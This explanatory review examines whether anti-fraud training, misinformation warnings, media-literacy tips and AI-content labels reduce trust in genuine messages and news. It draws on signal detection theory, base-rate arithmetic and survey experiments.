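# How anti-fraud training and AI-content warnings affect trust in genuine content

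## Warnings, training and labels against deception, and what general distrust means

Banks, employers, governments and online platforms try to protect people from deception partly by teaching them to expect it. They run exercises against phishing, in which someone sends messages that imitate a trusted organisation to steal passwords or money. They also publish tips for judging the news, warn about deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images that pass for real ones), and label AI-generated content. These measures are meant to lower belief in fake items, which here means false news stories, deepfakes shown as real, phishing emails and scams. Some researchers suspect that they also lower belief in genuine items, meaning messages, stories, images and recordings that are what they appear to be.

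A bank's fraud alert shows how this could happen. In *Real or Fake?*, a post on the blog of the security company TrustedSec, a consultant who has run phishing training describes receiving the alert by email. It gave the cardholder's full name and the last four digits of the card, and asked for a click on "yes" or "no" to confirm a declined charge. The consultant ran the checks that phishing courses teach and found that the links, images and mail server used three different, unfamiliar domains. The bank's own advice page listed a request to click a link and enter personal information as a sign of a phony email, and this email made that request. The consultant writes that, at that point, they would have told a less technical friend to delete the email and call the number on the back of the card. Some days later the consultant called that number, and the bank immediately asked about the charge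 in the email. The alert was genuine, and the bank had apparently sent it through the commercial bulk-mail services it used for marketing. A friend who deleted the email and forgot to call would have missed a real warning of theft.

Troy Hunt, who trains technology professionals in security, mistook genuine calls from his bank for a scam. In *When Bank Communication is Indistinguishable from Phishing Attacks*, he recalls hanging up on two calls from someone who claimed to work for the bank, asked for his date of birth and would not let him call back on the number from the bank's website. After a third call, he rang the bank to report a scam. The bank told him that his account was overdrawn and that its staff had been trying to reach him for days.

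### Five kinds of measure

The broadest measure is the general warning, a message that fakes exist or are common, not attached to any particular item. Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026), an October guide to banking scams, warns that AI has made such scams "nearly impossible to detect on instinct alone". According to The Irish Times' *Bank of Ireland warns of surge in text scams targeting customers* (2026), the bank gave a more specific warning in June, asking people to be suspicious of text messages about declined transactions. Fraudsters send such texts, but banks also send alerts about declined transactions, as the TrustedSec consultant found.

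Media-literacy tips teach people how journalists produce news and how to judge what they read. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* (2023) mentions, among many examples, a video explaining that credible news and false information often appear side by side online. Other tips prompt readers to think about their own biases.

Inoculation, also known as prebunking, is named after vaccination. Teachers show people weakened forms of manipulation techniques so that they can resist the real thing later. *Phishing attacks*, guidance for employers from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a similar exercise without using the term. Some companies have staff write their own phishing emails, which gives them a fuller view of how such emails influence a reader.

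An item label marks a single item, as when a platform puts "AI-generated" on an image or "disputed" on a news story. Emails can also carry labels. In the experiment in *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a company placed warnings at the top of individual suspicious emails in selected employees' mail program.

The same company had a contractor send employees simulated phishing emails, an exercise that now makes up much training against phishing and scams. Employees who fell for an email, for instance by clicking the link, were taken to a web page that explained phishing, though they didn't have to read it. They could also press a button to report any email they found suspicious. According to CREST, a British research centre on security threats, organisations use such exercises to find out which employees fall for what, to teach them as soon as they make a mistake, and sometimes as grounds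 for penalties. Training for the public is simpler. *I just received a suspicious-looking message. What do I do?* (2021), from the Canadian government campaign Get Cyber Safe, has a flow chart in which readers first check whether they have an account with the bank in question. Those who don't are told that the message is a scam and that they should delete it, while those who do go on to check the sender's address.

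These measures overlap, and a single course may include several of them, but they differ considerably in how much they help a person judge a particular message. An accurate label establishes a fact about one item. A checklist supplies clues that may or may not fit. A bare warning that scams are everywhere gives people no way to tell one message from another, so it can only make them more suspicious of all messages.

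### Two kinds of error, and who pays for them

An item can be genuine or fake, and a person who sees it can believe it or judge it fake, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | The person judges it fake | The person believes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Fake item** | A hit. The deceiver gets nothing; the recipient spends some time and attention. | The recipient usually pays, and sometimes a bank, an employer or a stranger does. |
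| **Genuine item** | A false alarm. The recipient misses something true, and the honest sender fails to get through. | Communication works as intended. |

The harm from believing a fake is easy to see. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Bank said victim of text message scam was grossly negligent* describes how Brian, a British customer, lost £7,000 after a text message warned him of a fraudulent payment and gave him a number to ring. The text had appeared in the same thread as real messages from his bank. The bank refused to refund him. The harm can also fall on people who made no mistake. Hunt's *A Sneaky Phish Just Grabbed my Mailchimp Mailing List* describes how he entered his password on a fake login page in March 2025, and the attackers took about 16,000 records of people who had subscribed to his blog, nearly half of whom had already unsubscribed.

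False alarms are harder to count. When a customer deletes a genuine bank alert, it leaves no trace unless the bank follows it up or the theft goes ahead. Hunt's overdrawn account came to light only because he rang to complain. The episode also cost the bank money, because it cut the interest rate on his loans after his formal complaint. Employers who judge their training by the share of staff who click on simulated phishing emails miss false alarms altogether. The NCSC suggests that they also count how many people report such emails, and says that reports can show which genuine emails staff mistake for phishing.

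Judging whether a message is genuine takes time, even when the judgment is correct. The NCSC warns that no one could examine every email in depth and still get through a day's work, because reading emails and clicking links is part of the job.

### Doubt, distrust and withdrawal

People mean quite different things when they say that "trust" has fallen. They may mean that a person doubts one genuine item. The TrustedSec consultant, for example, doubted an email but still trusted the bank enough to ring it and accept the answer. A person can wrongly doubt one message without coming to distrust anything else.

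A person may also come to trust a source or an institution less. Hunt, for example, concluded that banks cannot be relied on to communicate in ways that do not look suspicious. In companies, employees may come to trust their employer less. The NCSC holds that simulated phishing erodes trust between employees and the security team, who may seem to be setting traps, although CREST cautions that researchers have not directly tested some of these claims. Media literacy teachers have a similar concern. They want students to become sceptics, who look critically at a story, but fear they will become cynics, who dismiss the press before reading it.

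Withdrawal is the behaviour of not reading, not answering or not acting on messages. It can follow from distrust, as when Hunt proposes throwing many of the banks' real messages into the same junk folder as the scams. But people also ignore messages they have no reason to disbelieve. *Phishing scam victim loses $3,456 claim against bank after failing to act* (Toh, 2026) describes a man in Singapore whose bank alerted him several times over eight days that someone had added his card to Apple Pay. He did not use Apple Pay, assumed the alerts did not concern him and did nothing. Scammers then made 22 purchases with the card. A tribunal left the loss with him because he had failed to respond. Nothing in the report suggests he took the alerts for scams, so a study that counted only unanswered messages would have misclassified him as distrustful.

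General distrust here means lower belief in both genuine and fake items, without a better ability to tell them apart. A single deleted email cannot establish it, and neither can a drop in belief in fakes, which is what warnings, training and labels are meant to produce. Researchers have to look at how people judge both kinds of item and separate their ability to tell them apart from an overall tendency to judge items fake.

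### "Made by AI" and "false"

Labels on AI-made content show where an item came from, but readers may take them as a verdict on whether it is true, which is a separate question. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* defines misinformation as information that is false or that conflicts with expert knowledge or evidence, a definition that doesn't depend on who or what produced it. Human experts wrote the simulated phishing emails in *Phishing in Organizations*. Hunt, by contrast, quoted an overview from Google's AI while trying to find out why the mailing-list company had kept the addresses of people who had unsubscribed. He told his readers that a machine had written it and added that it seemed "on point".

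Whether an AI-made item is fake depends on how someone presents it. A synthetic video of a politician is fake if a user posts it as footage of a real speech, but not if it is clearly labelled as AI-made. A viewer who reads that label is right to stop believing that the speech took place, but a reader who sees the same label on an accurate summary of a company's policy would be wrong to conclude that the policy does not exist. Experiments on labels therefore need to specify which belief a label should weaken: that an event happened, that a text is accurate, or that a human made the item.

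### Why people believe by default

The best-known account of why warnings might matter is truth-default theory, developed by Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma. It starts from the claim that people believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. Levine argues that in this default state, the thought that a message might be false does not occur to people at all, which is more than a tendency to answer "true" when asked. He first saw the tendency to believe as lazy thinking, but now regards it as useful and as a help to correct judgement.

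Levine gives two reasons for believing others by default. Communication could not function otherwise, and most people are honest most of the time. In *When to believe lies*, he asks readers to imagine a world in which nobody could take honesty for granted. Everyone would have to assess every piece of information they received, and people would get stuck in uncertainty. Cooperation would also suffer, since both it and conversation depend on accepting many things people have no time to check.

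Levine (2021) accepts in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that people who believe others by default are right about honest messages but fooled by lies. This works well where lies are rare. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* describes truth bias as changing the direction of people's errors without improving their overall accuracy. General distrust would shift errors the other way, toward disbelieving honest messages, also without improving overall accuracy.

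Certain triggers can break the default: a motive to lie, a dishonest manner, a story that contradicts itself or the known facts, or information from a third party. Most of these concern the message or its sender, but a general warning is third-party information about messages at large, so it can trigger suspicion of an item that has nothing wrong with it. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* takes up this possibility, asking whether constant talk of misinformation replaces the truth bias with a "deception bias" towards accurate news. On Levine's account, however, people who have begun to consider whether a message is false may still lean towards believing it.

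Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*, describe a rival to the view that belief is passive, the psychologist Chris Street's adaptive-lie-detector theory. On this view, people look for reliable clues and, when they find none, make an educated guess, usually that the message is true, because most communication is honest. If belief rests on a guess about how common deception is, telling people that it is common should directly lower their belief, whether or not the message in front of them looks odd. Levine also developed his theory for communication between people, and *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* raises the possibility that the default toward belief is weaker online.

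### When suspicion is deserved

A fall in trust is harmful only when it goes further than the evidence warrants. Believing by default serves people well because deception is rare, but in some channels it may no longer be rare enough. Brian's scam text appeared among real ones from his bank, and a customer who trusted that thread completely was too confident. Suppose that nine in ten texts of a certain kind are genuine and nothing in them separates the real from the fake. Then ninety per cent confidence is right for each text, including the genuine ones. A warning that brings someone down from certainty to that level helps them, even though it lowers their belief in genuine messages. If it brings them down to fifty per cent, it has gone too far and left them worse off than they would be at ninety.

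By that standard the consultant's doubts about the bank's email were reasonable. Three unknown domains and a request that the bank itself had warned against were evidence of fraud, even though the email was genuine. Much of the blame belongs to the bank. Genuine messages that look fake also teach people to overlook real signs of fraud. When Hunt landed on the fake login page, his password manager did not fill in his password, which should have stopped him. He carried on because legitimate services often move their login pages to new addresses, which also keeps password managers from filling in passwords.

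How people act on a doubt matters at least as much as the doubt itself. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman, in Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman*, defends the delays that fraud checks cause and advises people to verify an organisation through its official website or published contact details. When Hunt refused to identify himself to a caller from American Express, the caller told him to turn over his card and ring the number on the back. Such a call takes a few minutes, whereas a person who deletes a genuine message out of suspicion may miss everything it said. Readers who doubt an accurate news report have no equivalent number to ring. They can look for other outlets that carry it, but this takes more effort and does not help those who already doubt those outlets too.

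## What theory predicts: discrimination, response bias and base rates

After a phishing course, employees may reject more phishing emails because they recognise them better, or because they have become more willing to reject any email. Signal detection theory offers a way to tell which. According to Landy's *Signal Detection Theory*, it grew out of 1950s work on signals in noisy communication channels, and researchers have since applied it to memory, mammogram reading and airport baggage checks. In *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, Batailler, Brannon and colleagues argue that many studies of fake news had confused the ability to tell real news from fake with a general readiness to call news fake.

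### Evidence and threshold

The theory assumes that a person combines all the clues about an item into a single score for how strongly they suggest it is fake. For an email, the clues might include an unfamiliar domain, an urgent tone and a request for a password. The scores of genuine items and the scores of fakes each follow a bell curve. Fakes score higher on average, but the two curves overlap. The genuine bank alert that puzzled the TrustedSec consultant, for instance, would have scored higher than many scams. The person sets a threshold and judges any item that scores above it to be fake.

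Discrimination (d′, or "d prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Response bias (c) is the position of the threshold. As long as the curves overlap, someone who lowers the threshold catches more fakes but also rejects more genuine items, and no threshold avoids both kinds of error.

Researchers cannot observe the curves or the threshold directly, but they can work out both values from the hit rate (the share of fakes that people judge fake) and the false-alarm rate (the share of genuine items that people judge fake):

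d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 69% into about 0.5, 84% into about 1 and 31% into about −0.5.

Suppose that before a training course people judge 69% of fakes and 31% of genuine items to be fake. Then d′ is 0.5 − (−0.5), or 1, and c is 0, so they lean neither way. After the course they catch 84% of fakes but also reject 50% of genuine items. Their d′ is still 1 (1 − 0), but c has fallen to −0.5. They catch more fakes only because the course has made them more distrustful in general, lowering their threshold for calling an item fake by half a standard deviation. If hits had risen to 84% while false alarms stayed at 31%, d′ would have risen to about 1.5, and the trainees would have become better at telling fakes from genuine items.

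Another way to measure discrimination is to plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The result is called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the corner where a person judges nothing fake to the corner where they judge everything fake. The trainees' results before and after the course are two points on the same curve. Better discrimination would put their results on a higher curve, closer to the corner with all hits and no false alarms. Researchers can get several points from one person by asking for ratings, such as confidence from 1 to 5, and treating each step of the scale as a separate threshold.

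The area under the ROC curve summarises discrimination in one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect performance. Landy proves that it equals the share of correct answers in a different task, where a person sees one fake and one genuine item and must pick the fake. With a d′ of 1, the area is about 0.76, so the trainees would pick correctly about three times in four, both before and after the course.

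A d′ calculated from one pair of rates assumes that the two bell curves have the same width. Fakes may well vary more than genuine items, since they range from clumsy scams to polished deepfakes. If they do, a change of threshold alone can alter d′. An area based on several points depends less on the assumption of equal widths.

The sign of c depends on which kind of item a study treats as the target, so comparisons between studies have to take this into account. Here the target is a fake, so a negative c means a leaning towards "fake". Batailler and colleagues treat real news as the target, as do Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023) in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*. For them a hit is a true story judged true, and the trainees' c of −0.5 would become +0.5, although d′ and the area would stay the same. Landy measures the threshold from the centre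 of the curve for non-targets, so the c used here equals his value minus half of d′.

A single value of c can also hide differences between kinds of items. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, distinguish people's overall threshold from myside bias, the tendency to accept information more readily when it fits their views. A warning could leave people's trust in stories that fit their views unchanged but make them reject all other stories, whether true or false. The average c would then show a modest rise in distrust, even though people had stopped believing genuine news that conflicted with their views.

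### The same training at two base rates

The number of errors people make in practice depends on their hit and false-alarm rates and on the base rate, which is the share of fakes among the items they see. The table applies the trainees' results to 1,000 items.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5% fake:** fakes caught, out of 50 | 34.5 | 42 | +7.5 |
| **5% fake:** genuine items rejected, out of 950 | 294.5 | 475 | +180.5 |
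| **50% fake:** fakes caught, out of 500 | 345 | 420 | +75 |
| **50% fake:** genuine items rejected, out of 500 | 155 | 250 | +95 |

When half the items are fake, the course leads people to catch 75 more fakes and reject 95 more genuine items, which seems a reasonable trade-off. When 5% are fake, they reject about 24 more genuine items for each extra fake they catch. An experiment that uses equal numbers of genuine and fake items therefore makes training look better than it would be for an inbox where fakes are rare, even if it measures both rates correctly.

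### The discernment score and its critics

Many researchers use a simpler measure, the discernment score, which is the average belief in genuine items minus the average belief in fake ones. Before the course, the trainees believe 69% of genuine items and 31% of fakes, which gives a score of 0.38. Afterwards, they believe 50% of genuine items and 16% of fakes, which gives a score of 0.34. A researcher who relied on this score would conclude that the course had made people slightly worse at telling genuine from fake, although their discrimination has not changed.

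The opposite mistake is probably more common, because people tend to believe by default. Trusting readers might catch only 31% of fakes and reject 7% of genuine items, which again gives a d′ close to 1 and a score of 0.24. If a warning only makes them more suspicious, so that they catch 69% of fakes and reject 31% of genuine items, their score rises to 0.38. For a given level of discrimination, the score is highest when people have no bias toward accepting or rejecting items. Added suspicion will therefore raise a trusting group's score, which looks like learning, and lower a neutral group's, which looks like harm.

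Rating scales create a further difficulty because people can change the ratings they give without changing their opinions. Higham and colleagues' criticism focuses on this problem, and they give the example of Higham's own essay marking. His marks averaged about 70% in Canada. When he moved to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark, he had to re-mark his first batch to average about 62%, though his opinion of the essays had not changed.

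Higham and colleagues then model people who rate news stories from 1 (fake) to 7 (true). Discrimination stays fixed at one standard deviation, and only the use of the scale varies. If people spread their ratings across the scale, the discernment score is 0.997 points. If they demand more evidence before giving a high rating, it rises to 1.184. If they give mostly 1s and 7s, it is 2.180, more than double the first score. The area under the ROC curve varies by only 0.019 across the three cases, so Higham and colleagues recommend it instead. The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion, as it did when they reanalysed results from *Bad News*, an online inoculation game, and found that players' threshold had changed but their discrimination had not.

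Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) argue for the discernment score in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*. They wrote before this criticism appeared, and they criticize the cruder practice of asking people to rate only false stories. Such a study would count an intervention as a success if it made people disbelieve everything. Guay and colleagues argue that people should hold accurate beliefs, and that disbelieving true content can be as harmful as believing false content. For example, someone who rejects accurate information about a vaccine may end up believing that the vaccine doesn't work. They also want researchers to report the effects on true and false items separately, because an intervention that raises belief in everything can have the same effect on the score as one that lowers belief in everything.

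Much of the disagreement comes from the two papers' different aims. Guay and colleagues want to know how accurate people's beliefs are after an intervention, whatever the reason. The score measures this when answers are yes or no, true and false items are equal in number, and both kinds of error are equally serious. Its fall from 0.38 to 0.34 matches a fall in the trainees' correct answers from 69% to 67%. But the score cannot show whether people have learned to tell fakes from genuine items, which is what Higham and colleagues ask and what matters for identifying general distrust.

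Even as a measure of accuracy, the score needs adjusting when fakes are rare. When 5% of items are fake, the trainees' correct answers fall from 69% to 52%, but the score barely reflects this loss because it gives genuine and fake items equal weight. Guay and colleagues suggest that researchers might give more weight to belief in true content because there is so much more of it, and ask them to state their weights before the experiment begins.

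*Beyond Belief* (2026) applies the separate measures to language models, which can also be too ready to believe or disbelieve what they read. Most of the interventions it tests changed the models' threshold more than their discrimination. On GPT-OSS-20B, warnings and sets of examples moved c by 0.34 to 0.38 towards disbelief, while the area under the ROC curve rose by less than 0.035. There were exceptions on Gemma-2-27B-IT, where a bare warning raised the area by 0.061, and one way of supplying machine-generated examples of misinformation lowered it by 0.072 and made the model more sceptical. These results show that a warning can affect a model's discrimination as well as its bias, but they don't show how people would react.

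### When a low threshold is rational

Signal detection theory gives an exact rule for how suspicious a person should be, based on how common fakes are and how harmful each kind of error is, so a lower threshold is sometimes correct.

Let p be the base rate, and suppose that the evidence about an item is L times as likely to occur if the item is fake as it is if the item is genuine. Statisticians call L the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the item is fake are L × p/(1 − p). A person who judges it fake risks a false alarm, and the expected cost is the probability that the item is genuine times the cost of a false alarm. A person who believes it risks a miss, and the expected cost is the probability that it is fake times the cost of a miss. Judging the item fake is the better choice when it has the lower expected cost, which is when

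L > [(1 − p)/p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

If 5% of items are fake and both errors are equally bad, the right-hand side is 19, so the evidence would have to favour "fake" by more than 19 to 1. People with a d′ of 1 almost never have evidence that strong, so they would catch fewer than one fake in a hundred. Their best strategy would be to believe nearly everything, which would make them right about 95% of the time. Levine's claim that belief by default serves people well where lies are rare follows from the same arithmetic.

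If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the right-hand side falls to 0.95. A person should then judge an item fake even when the evidence is evenly balanced, although 95% of items are genuine. The trainees used almost exactly this threshold before the course. The course added roughly 24 false alarms for each extra fake caught, so the lower threshold they adopted afterwards is an improvement only if a miss is more than about 24 times as harmful as a false alarm. If half the items were fake, a miss would only need to be about 1.3 times as harmful.

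The "cost" of an error here is the difference between the outcome of a wrong answer and that of a right one. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* gives a separate value to each of the four possible outcomes and weights it by how often that outcome occurs. The best threshold gives the highest total. Costs can also vary from one occasion to the next, as in the paper's example of a commuter who might cycle into light or heavy rain. The best threshold for the average cost then differs from the average of the best thresholds for light and heavy rain. The same applies to phishing, where one mistake may cost nothing and another may empty an account.

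For messages about money, a very low threshold for suspicion is easy to defend, provided that people check their doubts. Brian's miss cost him £7,000, while a false alarm would have meant only a phone call. Landy describes airport screening in similar terms: a false alarm leads to a suitcase search, whereas a miss could lead to a hijacking, so the difference in harm favours a low threshold even though the rarity of weapons favours a high one. With news, doubts take more effort to settle, and believing one false story often does little damage. The harm from a miss is therefore probably much closer to the harm from a false alarm, and the same amount of suspicion does more harm than it does with messages about money.

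According to Landy, experiments typically find that when targets become rarer or one kind of error has worse consequences, people move their threshold in the right direction but less than the rule requires. Their estimates of probability may be distorted, or their evidence may not follow the bell curves that the theory assumes, in which case their choices could be better than they look.

### How common fakes are

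Estimates of the base rate vary greatly. Guay and colleagues write that explicitly false content is rare on social media compared with true content and often comes from a few people, but they give no percentage. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026) reported in October that Hany Farid, a leading deepfake expert, estimates that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake.

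These statements may conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different things. Guay and colleagues compare explicitly false content with true content on social media, and they were writing in 2023, when convincing AI-made video was much less common. Farid's estimate is about widely viewed content across the internet, where a few popular fakes can attract a large share of views. CBS News' summary of the interview doesn't include Farid's method or his definition of a fake. If he includes AI-made pictures that nobody presents as real, many of them are not fakes in the sense used here.

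Neither estimate applies directly to bank texts or work email. Base rates differ between channels and between kinds of message within a channel. For example, a text about a declined transaction is more likely to be a scam than a dentist's reminder. If rejecting a genuine message is as bad as trusting a fake one, any evidence favouring "fake" is enough to justify rejection when the base rate is 50%. At a base rate of 5%, the evidence must favour "fake" by 19 to 1, and at 1% by 99 to 1. Someone who hears that half of what people see online is fake, and applies that figure to a newspaper's website, will reject many accurate reports.

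### Why people miss rare fakes

When fakes are rare, people miss a larger share of them. Psychologists first studied this low-prevalence effect in visual search. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when a target appeared on 50% of trials, 16% when it appeared on 10% and 30% when it appeared on 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists later studies that found the effect in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards, and notes that researchers have found it very hard to reduce.

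Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, found the same effect with deepfakes. They showed people silent clips of faces lasting up to 12 seconds and told them after each answer whether they had been right. When half the clips were deepfakes, people caught 73.3% of them and wrongly rejected 28.1% of the genuine clips. When a fifth were deepfakes, a separate group caught only 54.8%. Discrimination did not change significantly, but the threshold for answering "fake" rose sharply, so people needed more obvious signs of tampering.

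This change was sensible, but by the threshold rule it was too small. With a fifth of the clips fake and both kinds of error counted equally, a c of about 1.1 would have produced the fewest errors. If discrimination stayed the same, the hit rate of 54.8% implies that c was only about 0.5. By that standard, people were still too ready to reject genuine clips, even though they missed nearly half the deepfakes.

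*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, a study of breast-cancer screening, takes a similar view of the effect. When only 1% of cases contained a cancer, clinicians missed cancers that they found when half the cases contained one. The paper describes reluctance to report rare events as usually wise, but it is dangerous in screening because a missed cancer does much more harm than an unnecessary follow-up.

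For the same reason, simulated phishing may make employees more suspicious even if it teaches them nothing about what phishing looks like. Each simulated email raises the share of suspicious messages they meet at work, which should lower their threshold for judging an email to be phishing. They would then catch more real attacks but also doubt more genuine emails.

Rarity may also affect how carefully people look. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people searching X-ray images of baggage look directly at fewer objects and decide more quickly that nothing is there. In the deepfake experiments, Josephs and colleagues showed some people only two seconds of each clip and gave others a counting task while they watched. Hits fell to 65.3% and 67.4%, and discrimination fell in both groups. If a general warning makes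 people look more slowly and carefully, it could therefore improve their discrimination as well as lower their threshold.

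## Experiments with general warnings and media-literacy tips

Researchers test general warnings and media-literacy tips in much the same way. They show the warning or tips to some randomly chosen participants and something unrelated to the rest. A few minutes later, they ask everyone how much they believe a set of claims, news stories or videos. If participants who saw the warning or tips believe the genuine items less than the others do, researchers count the difference as an unwanted effect.

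Early experiments found that warnings and tips could lower trust in true news as well as false news. According to van Erkel, van Aelst and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Disinformation with News Literacy Interventions*, Clayton and colleagues (2020) showed a general warning about "fake news", with advice on recognising it, to Americans, who then rated both true and false news as less accurate. Guess and colleagues (2020) also found lower ratings for both, but the fall was larger for false news. Freeze and colleagues (2021) studied this side effect as the "tainted truth effect", in which a warning about misinformation also discredits accurate information. Later experiments tried to reduce the effect by changing the wording.

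### Fact-checks, tips and news coverage in three countries

The broadest test comes from Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. In autumn 2022 they ran online survey experiments with 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. In each country, six groups saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, and a seventh served as the control. The posts contained fact-checks, media-literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, either in the usual form or in a redesigned form intended to do less damage to trust.

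Each redesign changed one feature. The redesigned fact-check focused on the false claim itself instead of the person or outlet behind it. The redesigned tips taught people to spot political bias instead of "fake news". The usual news coverage described the threat of misinformation without indicating its extent, and the redesigned coverage added that misinformation is not widespread.

Participants then rated three true and two false claims on a scale from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate"). The researchers had made up the false claims, so nobody could have seen them before. The table gives the change in belief compared with the control group, in points on that scale. A dash means the change was not statistically significant.

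| | US: false claims | US: true claims | Poland: false claims | Poland: true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fact-check, usual** (who made the claim) | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.21 | – |
| **Fact-check, redesigned** (the claim itself) | −0.37 | – | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| **Tips, usual** (spotting fake news) | −0.14 | – | – | – |
| **Tips, redesigned** (spotting bias) | – | −0.10 | – | −0.16 |
| **News coverage, usual** (no context) | −0.14 | −0.13 | – | −0.13 |
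| **News coverage, redesigned** (with context) | −0.27 | −0.13 | – | −0.14 |

Fact-checks worked best. In the United States, they lowered belief in false claims at least about three times as much as belief in true ones, and they were the only measures that improved the discernment score. The usual news coverage came close to producing general distrust, because it lowered Americans' belief in true and false claims by almost the same amount. In Poland, it lowered belief in true claims but had no significant effect on belief in false ones, and the discernment score fell.

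The paper's abstract states that all the interventions reduced belief in false information. In the detailed results, however, only the fact-checks reduced it in Poland, and the tips on bias did not reduce it in the United States.

The redesigned versions significantly lowered belief in true claims in five of the six cases in the table, and the usual versions did so in three. Direct comparisons between the two versions mostly found no significant difference, so this does not show that the redesigns were worse. But it does count against the idea that a small change of emphasis prevents the drop in belief. The differences between versions may have been too slight for people to notice, as more than a third of participants failed a question that checked whether they had taken in the message. However, Hoes and colleagues found the same pattern among those who passed.

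Ordinary tips on spotting fake news were the only measure that did not significantly reduce belief in true claims in either country. Tips on spotting bias reduced belief in true claims in both countries without reducing belief in false claims in either. Hoes and colleagues suggest that part of the public may not distinguish biased news from fake news. If so, someone who has just learned to look for bias could find it in an accurate political claim and judge the claim inaccurate.

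The losses per person were small. A fall of 0.125 points would result if one reader in eight rated each true claim one step lower on the scale and the other seven did not change their ratings. In the American sample, the significant losses for true claims were between 0.15 and 0.19 standard deviations.

Participants also rated their trust in journalists, scientists, fact-checkers, traditional media, university professors, social media and the government. Most of the interventions did not affect this trust in any of the three countries, although people doubted particular claims a little more.

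In Hong Kong, none of the interventions significantly changed belief in true or false claims, although the estimates pointed in similar directions. Only 9% of that sample was 55 or older, compared with about a third in the other two countries. Hoes and colleagues suggest that younger people may already know more about misinformation, so one more message changes little, or that political opinion in Hong Kong is too settled for such messages to matter.

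### Messages that try to protect trust in accurate news

A general warning can lower belief in accurate news even when people see no fake news. *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?* reports an experiment from January 2022 in which 1,305 Americans each read one message and then rated the credibility of four true news headlines from 0 to 100. One version of the warning read "our current information environment is threatened by the spread of misinformation", and the other was about climate change misinformation. Other participants read a misinformation article, the same article followed by a fact-check, or a reassuring announcement that relatively few people see false information and that the danger is no reason to distrust all news. The control group read about the restoration of a painting.

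People who had read the warning found the true headlines less credible than the control group did. So did people who had read the misinformation, unless they had then read a fact-check. The reassuring announcement made no difference compared with the control message, but people who read it found the headlines more credible than people who read the warning did. The paper suggests from this that reassurance could help where warnings are common, but the experiment did not test that because nobody read both the warning and the reassurance.

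All the headlines were true, so the experiment cannot show whether the warning caused general distrust or also helped people recognise fakes. The researchers used only true headlines because people mostly see accurate news, and because a false headline among the four might itself have made participants suspicious. They also removed the news outlets' names, which readers normally use to judge a story. This may partly explain why the average rating was only 56 out of 100.

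Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Striking the balance between fake and real*, showed 1,105 Americans eight true and eight false statements, half of them about the war in Ukraine, and asked them to judge each one true or false or answer "unsure". Some participants had first read a warning titled "How to spot fake news and misleading information", which advised them to be sceptical of headlines. Others had read similar advice titled "How to recognize trustworthy and accurate information", which also assured them that most regular news can be trusted. Each message had a general version and one about Ukraine.

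None of the four messages significantly changed belief in true or false statements. Scores for true statements could range from −8 to 8, and the two warnings changed them by −0.08 and −0.19, with a standard error of 0.25. The experiment therefore could not rule out a loss of about 4% of the scale's length, which is as large as the losses Hoes and colleagues found among their American participants.

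The statements were also very hard to judge. For example, fact-checkers had rated it true that crime in the United States had fallen to its lowest level in 27 years, but 60% of participants judged it false. For several other statements, the most common answer was "don't know".

Hameleers and van der Meer then ran an unplanned analysis that let the effect of a message vary with a person's trust in the media. They report that the general warning lowered the score for true statements by 1.26 points, and they treat this as support for their hypothesis that warnings harm belief in accurate information. But in a model of this kind, 1.26 is the estimated loss for someone whose media trust is zero, and the sample average was 3.62. The model implies a loss of about 0.2 points for someone of average trust, a loss of about 0.7 for someone one standard deviation below average, and a gain of about 0.4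 for someone one standard deviation above. General warnings may therefore do the most harm among people who already distrust the media, though an unplanned analysis can only suggest this.

The best evidence that tips can avoid reducing trust in genuine content comes from van Erkel and colleagues, who tested 3,616 people in the Netherlands and Flanders in spring 2023. Three groups each read five tips, such as checking an article's sources and language. The tips explained how to recognise "fake news" in one group, reliable news in another, and both in the third. A control group read no tips. Everyone then rated a true article about pesticides, from the Dutch public broadcaster's website, and a false article claiming that genetically modified food causes cancer.

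All three versions lowered belief in the false article, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale for the "fake news" version, 0.22 for the mixed version and 0.15 for the "reliable news" version. None of them significantly changed belief in the true article. This result is more informative than Hameleers and van der Meer's because the sample was much larger. Even for the "fake news" version, the 95% confidence interval ruled out a drop in belief in the true article of more than 0.14 points, or about 2% of the scale's length. People who read the mixed version rated the true article significantly higher than people who read the "fake news" version. Tips that promote reliable news seem to work best when combined with a warning about fakes, since on their own they had the weakest effect on belief in the false article.

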